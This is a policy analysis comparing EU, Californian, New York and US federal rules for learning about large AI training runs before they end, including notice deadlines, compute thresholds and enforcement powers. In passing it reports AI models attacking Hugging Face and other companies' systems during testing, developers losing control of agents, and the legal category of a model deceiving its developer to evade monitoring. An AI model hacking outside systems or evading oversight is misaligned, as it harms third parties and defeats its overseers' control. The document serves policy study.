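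Lawyers argued that the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act's recitals give the Commission some support because they call for providers to manage systemic risk over a model's whole lifecycle, which begins, under the Commission's guidelines, at the start of the large pre-training run.

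The outcome also matters for training runs. If the exemption covers a test in which a model broke into another company's systems, it surely covers an uneventful training run that the developer describes as research. If the Commission wins, it will have better grounds to ask what companies with products in Europe are doing inside their laboratories. Even then, a developer with no European plans for the model would have a strong defence.

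### Forecasts under the Code of Practice

Providers give notice under Article 52 only once, and the notice may come late. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up in 2025, is meant to keep the AI Office informed more continuously. Providers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Under the chapter on safety and security, a signatory writes a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might cover models that help a novice, and a higher tier might cover models that can attack well-defended systems by themselves. The signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It must also choose trigger points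 during development at which it will run lighter tests, and it can define these by the amount of training compute.

A new signatory has to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of its first systemic-risk model, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The signatory submits a fuller report on each model only around the time of release.

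These forecasts could help the AI Office decide which companies to watch most closely, since a company that expects to reach its next tier within six months deserves more attention than one that expects to take three years. They could also make a later notice more informative, because a very large run would stand out at a company that had predicted little change that year. But a forecast reflects what the company expected when it wrote the document, and a sudden run follows from something it did not expect. The Code requires a full reassessment of the framework at least once a year, so a breakthrough three months after a reassessment might not change the forecast until long after the run. The forecasts also concern capabilities and do not include a schedule of training runs.

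Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but that Meta has refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant part here. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included no large Chinese developer.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still notify under Article 52. It must also show by other means that it meets its remaining duties, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. According to the guidelines, it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. The AI Office also doesn't get the forecast from a non-signatory such as Meta, which has one of the largest stocks of chips in the world.

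### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent would be over €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

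The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. The Commission has not named the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests had not gone to every provider because officials had already been talking closely with some. In an October speech that Constantin quotes, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used among the topics. Her list did not include upcoming training runs, although Article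 91 would let the AI Office ask about them.

The Hugging Face case gives a rough idea of how quickly the Commission learns of problems inside a laboratory and how quickly it responds. OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials of the incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). An unsigned news report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had done so before the incidents became public. If that is right, the Commission learned of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI announced it publicly, though it still depended entirely on the companies to tell it.

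Huxiu reports that OpenAI staff had already noticed unusual communications by the model during tests in May and let training continue. No public account suggests that the Commission knew of this at the time.

The companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and in October sent formal requests about the incidents. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. A process that takes months is reasonable for a legal investigation into something that has already happened, but it is of little use against a training run that will end within days.

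The AI Office's small staff is part of the explanation. In June 2026 it had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan puts the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Only a few dozen models a year are likely to pass 10^25 FLOP, so 36 people can easily read every notice. But they would struggle to investigate an unexplained run at short notice while also examining finished models, assessing companies' frameworks and preparing two possible cases against large American laboratories.

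Outsiders can't easily tell whether providers are notifying the Commission. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, its website showed no sign of one. Some secondary accounts mention a list from May 2026 but don't lead to an official document, so it is safest to assume that none is public yet. A list would not give early warning of a training run, but researchers could compare it with their own estimates and point out missing models.

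The AI Office does have one channel that does not depend on a company's management. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool through which people working with AI providers can report possible violations securely and in confidence. An engineer who heard about the Monday decision could use it that evening, which would be faster than any other route in the Act. But the tool is for violations, and there probably wouldn't be one yet. The company has up to two weeks to notify, and it may have no duty to do so if it intends to keep the model for internal research. Officials could still telephone the company, but the engineer would be taking a personal risk to report something that may well be legal.

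### What the Commission could do about a run in progress

Suppose a notice or a message from an employee arrived on Tuesday, with a month of the run left. The Commission could first demand information under Article 91. If the answers were inadequate, or if the scientific panel issued an alert, it could evaluate the model under Article 92, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. It could bring in independent experts and hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before asking for access. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August and reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, sets detailed rules on access, the choice of experts and the company's right to respond before a fine.

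The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets it require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier reminded companies of the powers of restriction, withdrawal and recall in September, after the summer's incidents. These three powers concern a model's availability on the European market and do not include ordering a provider to stop a training run.

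Only the power to require risk reduction might let the Commission pause a training run. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with pre-training, so it could argue that the right way to reduce a particular risk is to pause training until the company has carried out certain tests. It has never tried this, and a company would have good grounds to resist, starting with the research exemption. The Commission would also first have to establish a serious risk, which is difficult with a half-trained model. If the chips are in Texas, European officials could not enforce the order there and could only threaten fines and loss of access to the European market.

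For a company with large European sales, that threat may be enough. The AI Office says it encourages close informal cooperation during training, and a phone call asking a signatory to wait a few days for an explanation would be much quicker than any procedure in the Act. A company that expects to release the finished model in Europe would be unwise to refuse. The same call would have very little influence on a government, or on a developer that intends to keep the model to itself.

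## State laws in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) in September 2025. It requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage risk and to report certain events after they happen. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not require them to notify anyone of a training run. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, before it took effect. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with such a law.

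### Who California's law covers

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a run, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has become one.

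A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of SB 53's duties, and all of its civil penalties, apply only to these companies. Revenue is a poor guide to who could carry out a sudden run, because a start-up could rent 100,000 H100-equivalents with investors' money before it had sold anything. The start-up would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released, but it would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

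The compute threshold also leaves out many important runs. McCandlish disclosed that these include the runs for most of the Claude models released in 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could train for 26 days and stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, and the resulting model would not count as a frontier model.

### What developers must disclose

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework on its website describing how it identifies models that could cause a catastrophe, reduces the risk, protects unreleased weights and manages internal use of its models. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage because a model helps with weapons, carries out crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or escapes control. The company must review the framework every year and publish material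 changes within 30 days. Readers may be able to infer from a framework that a company expects much stronger models, but the company doesn't have to list planned runs.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, but giving an outside tester access doesn't count. The report gives facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. It doesn't have to include the training compute or the training dates. A developer that never deploys a model doesn't have to publish a report on it.

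SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing, and the office doesn't have to agree to it. A large developer couldn't easily avoid making assessments, because its framework must cover them and it must follow its framework. But the framework only has to describe a review before a model is used "extensively" inside the company, and SB 53 doesn't define that word.

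Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death that results from the theft of a model's weights. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Starting a training run, however large, is not an incident, but the state might hear of a run before it ended if the model deceived its developer in this way during training.

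These definitions are so narrow that SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, considers this omission a mistake.

An employee could tell the state about a run much sooner, even before it began. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear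 and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster would probably not be in this protected group. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal activity, but starting a large run isn't illegal. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

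### A run used only inside the company

Suppose a large developer starts a run of just over 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents on Monday 4 January 2027. Training ends 29 days later, on 2 February. The company assesses the model that day and starts using it for its own research on 3 February. It never releases the model, and nothing goes wrong.

| Channel | When California would hear | What it would learn |
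|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Never | General policy, nothing about this run |
| Transparency report | Never, without a release | Nothing |
| Internal-use summary | 3 February at the earliest; 31 March if the company files by calendar quarter | The main points of a risk assessment, in confidence |
| Incident report | Never, without an incident | Nothing |
| Report by an employee | Any day, if someone comes forward | Whatever the employee knows |

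The company would therefore not have to tell the state anything until at least 3 February, the day after training ends, and would have to report that day only if a summary was due. A company that files by calendar quarter would send its summary 57 days after the run ends. If it had filed on 1 February, its next summary would arrive 88 days after the run ends on a quarterly schedule, or about 180 days after on a six-monthly one.

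The internal-use summary might not reveal the run even then. SB 53 doesn't specify what the summary must contain, so the company could describe the risks of its newest model without giving the compute, the number of chips or the date training began. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that permission doesn't cover internal-use summaries.

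A run on a million chips would take 29 days to reach 10^27 FLOP and would pass the threshold on the third day. A summary could come due during training, but it would cover the new model only if the company was already using an intermediate copy and had assessed the risk. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue wouldn't have to send a summary.

### Why California chose late disclosure

California nearly regulated training itself through SB 1047, a bill Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut the model down. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his veto message in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for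 legislators.

Newsom then commissioned a group of academics to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". It argued that companies know the most about their own models, so the state should make them disclose what they know and let outsiders examine it. The legislature's findings in SB 53 follow this reasoning. The legislature called for standardised reporting because voluntary disclosures had been inconsistent, and described incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of models after deployment. It also said it wanted to spare smaller companies, but it did not list early notice of training as an aim.

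The academics wanted oversight to cover models still inside the laboratory, because a capable model might learn to evade its developer's controls before release. The Assembly committee agreed that the most serious risks might emerge well before deployment. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models. After opponents objected, legislators replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries, reasoning in the final text that disclosing such information could threaten public safety. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

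Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The problem is worse for a run in progress, because journalists and officials have little reason for suspicion until a model appears or an incident occurs. A short notice at the start of the run, with the planned compute and expected end date, would give them something to check.

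One argument for a light law is that nobody yet knows which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before committing to stricter measures, but also urges California to get enough information on serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that even the quarterly summaries could become a formality that nobody learns from.

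That worry is fair for long reports, but a start notice could fit on half a page. A better argument against requiring one is that the Office of Emergency Services could do very little with it, because SB 53 gives the office no power to pause a run or demand more information about it. Early notice would be much more useful if the legislature also gave someone the authority to act on it.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, which could improve the threshold. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only advise, so any change would need a new law.

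### Penalties and the case against OpenAI

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The maximum fine for failing to file an internal-use summary would be about 0.2 per cent of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. There is no public sign of a penalty under the law. The first public figures on incidents and employees' reports, which will be anonymised, are due from 1 January 2027. The internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't tell how many summaries companies have filed.

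California's main action against an AI developer relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, but none under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

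The suit asks for court orders to stop the alleged practices, and such orders would go further than anything SB 53 provides. But the suit came about four months after the attack and nearly seven weeks after Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena. An attorney general who already had strong evidence could move faster, but would first have to know about the training run and persuade a judge that it was unlawful or a danger to the public.

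### New York's registration duty

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's law, including the definitions, the framework and the transparency report.

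New York is stricter about deadlines. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A large developer can depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries only if the state agrees. For the run that starts on 4 January, this would prevent the company from choosing a long delay on its own, but a summary on 31 March would still be on time.

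The larger difference is that New York requires registration. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. This is the closest either state comes to setting a precondition for training. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but need not mention its chips or planned runs. It lasts two years unless the ownership of the model or the reported facts change. A company can therefore register in December and start a record-breaking run in January without updating its statement.

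Registration would give some notice of a newcomer's first run above 10^26 FLOP, because the company would have to file by the time it began training in New York. For established developers, it would mainly give officials a name and telephone number to use if they heard of a run from another source. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $29,000 for a 29-day run. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model trained in Texas and used only by staff in San Francisco. Governments are exempt because the Act covers only nongovernmental organisations and individuals.

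New York could ask companies for more information without passing a new law. The Act lets the responsible office decide what the disclosure statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use these powers to require notice of planned training runs, though a company might argue that this went beyond what legislators intended.

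The new office, DIGIT, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and is just starting work. Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended Act has no whistleblower section, but James's office runs a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

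### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's administration opposes such state rules. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. According to Spangler, the order also announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. The White House argues that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with other countries.

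An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a statute overriding the law, or a court would have to find it invalid. Congress has already rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed a later attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill. Attorney General Bonta also objected when the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws.

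Both state laws were still on the books in early December 2026, and New York was registering developers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Both states can also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each report when they file the original.

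## US federal reporting: the rescinded rules and the bills that would replace them

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require companies to report large training runs while still planning them. Neither California nor New York requires such advance reports. The department surveyed AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the system had started. No federal rule now requires a company to report a training run.

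The abandoned proposal is still the closest the federal government has come to an early notice system, and it was detailed enough for us to assess how it would have handled a sudden training run. Members of Congress have since proposed three bills that would give the government more power over advanced models than Biden's order did, but the bills focus less on training runs.

### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

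Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 had two parts. The first applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report to the government their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how the companies protected those weights, and the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

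The second part required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whatever they used it for. Neither part depended on whether a company released a model, so the order also covered models for internal use, which the European and Californian rules handle badly. Separate provisions dealt with the foreign customers of cloud providers.

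A president needs legal authority to impose duties like these on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence. Under the Act, the government can demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including when it studies what American industry can supply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said in the Federal Register (2024) that this power extended to AI. According to BIS, manufacturers were already using AI models in military aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, so the government needed to know which companies were building the strongest models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use. BIS also wanted to know whether it should stimulate the development of particular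 models. The proposed rule would not have let BIS delay or stop a run.

BIS first collected this information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey only described the industry in early 2024, so BIS proposed the quarterly reports to keep the information current.

### What companies would have reported

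The proposal covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation set up under American law, including its foreign branches. An American company would have had to report a training run by its branch in Norway. A foreign company with no American subsidiary that rented chips in Virginia seems to fall outside the definition, although the cluster's American owner would have had to declare the machines.

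A company had to report if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on machines connected by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The first trigger counted any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning. A company that put 10^27 FLOP of reinforcement learning into a model it had already reported would have had to include that as a new run in its next report. The EU requires no second notice in that situation. The proposal was less clear about a model trained in several stages of, say, 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, because the threshold applied to a "training run" and the text didn't define when two stages counted as one.

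The second trigger corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but BIS didn't specify a precision, so a strict official who counted 8-bit operations might have applied the rule to about half as many. The executive order had counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS dropped that condition, which would have made it easier to include neighbouring buildings with fast links between them. A company with several clusters joined only by slower connections could still have kept each one below the threshold.

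Reports were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each was to cover the previous quarter and anything the company planned for the next six months, so a report on 15 April would include a run planned for September. In its first message, an email to BIS, the company only had to identify the runs or clusters that met the criteria.

BIS would then send questions about the company's training plans, security, model weights and red-team results, and could add others about safety or national security. The company had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct them, and it had seven days to reply to any later request for clarification. Once a company had reported something, it had to file every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing new to report.

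### A run between two reports

At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster that just reaches the capacity threshold completes 10^26 operations in 29 days. Reports were about 91 days apart, so a company could decide on a run, start it and finish it between two reporting dates. The table compares the planned run from the European example, which the developer decided on in March and started in June, with two runs that start on the day of the decision.

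| | Planned run | Sudden run just before a report | Sudden run just after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 March | 14 April | 16 April |
| Training starts | 1 June | 14 April | 16 April |
| Report due | 15 April | 15 April | 15 July |
| Training ends | 30 June | 13 May | 15 May |
| Warning time | 76 days | 28 days | −61 days |
| Answers due, if BIS asks the day after the report | 16 May | 16 May | 15 August |

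The system works reasonably well for the planned run. BIS learns of the run 76 days before training ends and has detailed answers before training begins. The EU's two-week deadline would give 107 days' warning, but only if the developer intended to release the model in Europe.

Whether BIS hears of a sudden run before it ends depends on when in the quarter the company decides to train. If the decision is equally likely to fall on any day and the company starts immediately, a 29-day run has about a one-in-three chance of overlapping a reporting date. A month of preparation raises the chance that BIS hears before the run ends to about two in three. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of could complete 10^26 operations in just over four days, and fewer than one in twenty such runs would overlap a reporting date. A run longer than a quarter would always overlap one. For example, 10^27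 operations would take 289 days on the cluster at the threshold, and BIS would hear of the run within the first 92 days.

Even a well-timed report might not have been much use. In the middle case, BIS would learn on the second day that a large run was under way, but the company could take until 16 May, three days after training ended, to answer questions about it. The 30-day limit suits a study of American industry, where answers aren't needed within the month.

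The six-month look-ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because it covers only what a company plans. A laboratory might intend in January to use its whole cluster if one of its experiments works, and the proposal doesn't specify whether that counts as a plan. A cautious legal department might report every run the company could conceivably do, and BIS would then struggle to tell which were likely.

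The cluster declarations would have been more useful. Before a sudden run began, BIS would usually have known for months that the cluster existed, where it was and who had it. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds in September 2024, few enough for officials to telephone them all in a day. If an employee or a newspaper had mentioned an unusual run, officials would have known which cluster was probably involved, and could have used the Defense Production Act to issue a subpoena or inspect the premises without waiting for the next quarterly report.

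Rented clusters would have been a weak point, because the proposal didn't say whether a customer who rents 100,000 chips has come "into possession" of them. If only the owner had to declare the cluster, BIS might have known where it was but not who was training on it. A holder of 90,000 H100s would not have had to declare its cluster, although it needs only three days longer than a holder at the threshold to complete 10^26 operations.

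BIS could have fixed most of the timing problem by keeping the quarterly reports and also requiring companies to send a one-line update within two days of deciding on a new run above the threshold. For the run that starts on 16 April, the update would arrive by 18 April, with 27 days of training left. This rule would still miss the many important runs that now stay below 10^26 operations. In 2024 that threshold seemed high enough, and BIS noted that it exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use.

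### Objections to the reporting system

When Biden signed the order, the trade association NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, complained that it would keep new companies out of the market and greatly expand federal power. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation.

The reports would not have been much of a burden. BIS expected them to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of work for one employee. The estimate may well be too low, since the questions about security and testing would need senior engineers and lawyers. But even ten times as much work wouldn't deter a company that can afford 100,000 chips. A start-up without that many chips would have had nothing to report.

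The legal objection was more serious. Critics argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for the armed forces, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise the safety of commercial software. The Act gives the government very broad power to collect information, and asking who is building the strongest models plainly bears on what industry could supply to the military. Asking whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon has less to do with military supply. BIS replied that the government had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such models, and that unreliable AI could cause fatal accidents in military equipment. Trump revoked Biden's order before any court had ruled on the objection.

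Companies also had reason to worry about leaks. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish it unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. That rule does not stop foreign spies, and a single office holding every leading laboratory's training plans and security measures would be an obvious target for them. This risk is a good reason to collect less. To give early warning of a run, a notice needs to include the expected compute, the start and end dates, and the cluster's location, but not how the company guards its weights.

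### What the revocation ended

Trump's revocation ended the Commerce Department's instructions to collect these reports. Three days later, in a second order, he directed agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered the new administration's AI policy. The quarterly reporting requirement never took effect because BIS never finalized its rule, and a proposed rule isn't binding even if the agency never formally withdraws it.

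The Defense Production Act didn't change, so a later president could order a similar survey without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant part of the Act. BIS sent out the January 2024 survey within three months of Biden's order, with no final rule in place. If an administration suddenly became worried about a particular company, a mandatory survey with a short deadline would probably be the fastest formal way to ask about its training plans.

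### The White House accord

The Trump administration has since moved towards some oversight, but it is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force.

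The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, is turning the accord into specific tasks. At its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a report on risks from AI in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

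None of the commitments in these accounts requires a company to tell the government about a training run. An outside auditor might well notice one, because moving most of a laboratory's chips to a single job is hard to hide from anyone examining its operations. But an auditor who visits every few months could easily miss a run of a few days, and one who noticed it would have no evident duty to report it to the government. The new incident reports would help only if something went wrong during training.

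The accord also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which own some of the world's largest clusters. A signatory that rents those clusters still has to keep its promises, but Microsoft could train a large model of its own in Atlanta without violating the accord.

The task force could use the minimum standards to fix this by asking each company to name an official contact and to call before it starts any run several times larger than its previous largest. A voluntary promise would do little to stop a company determined to hide a run, but it would still work for one that had made a breakthrough and had no particular wish to deceive the government.

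### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison mentions no duty in any of the bills to announce a training run in advance, so the government would usually learn of a run through some other requirement.

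| Bill | When the government would probably hear | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | During a newcomer's first large run, through registration | Dangerous models; the July version also mentions development |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Release of a model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal or outside use, and possibly during training | Release; also dangerous models in an emergency |

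Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act.

The July version covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Larger developers face stricter duties, and the bill measures size by how much a developer and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. That test would cover the well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test misses.

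The July version includes registration and emergency powers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. As in New York, officials would learn more from registration about a newcomer than about an established laboratory starting another run. The emergency powers go further than anything in the state laws. They would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Development would naturally include training, so the secretary could in principle stop a run partway through if the department knew about it.

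Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The earlier bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revision instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). States could go further than that minimum, and California is already considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three.

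Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the bill, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it first. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that OpenAI had already publicly called for licences for powerful models in the early debate over ChatGPT and its rivals.

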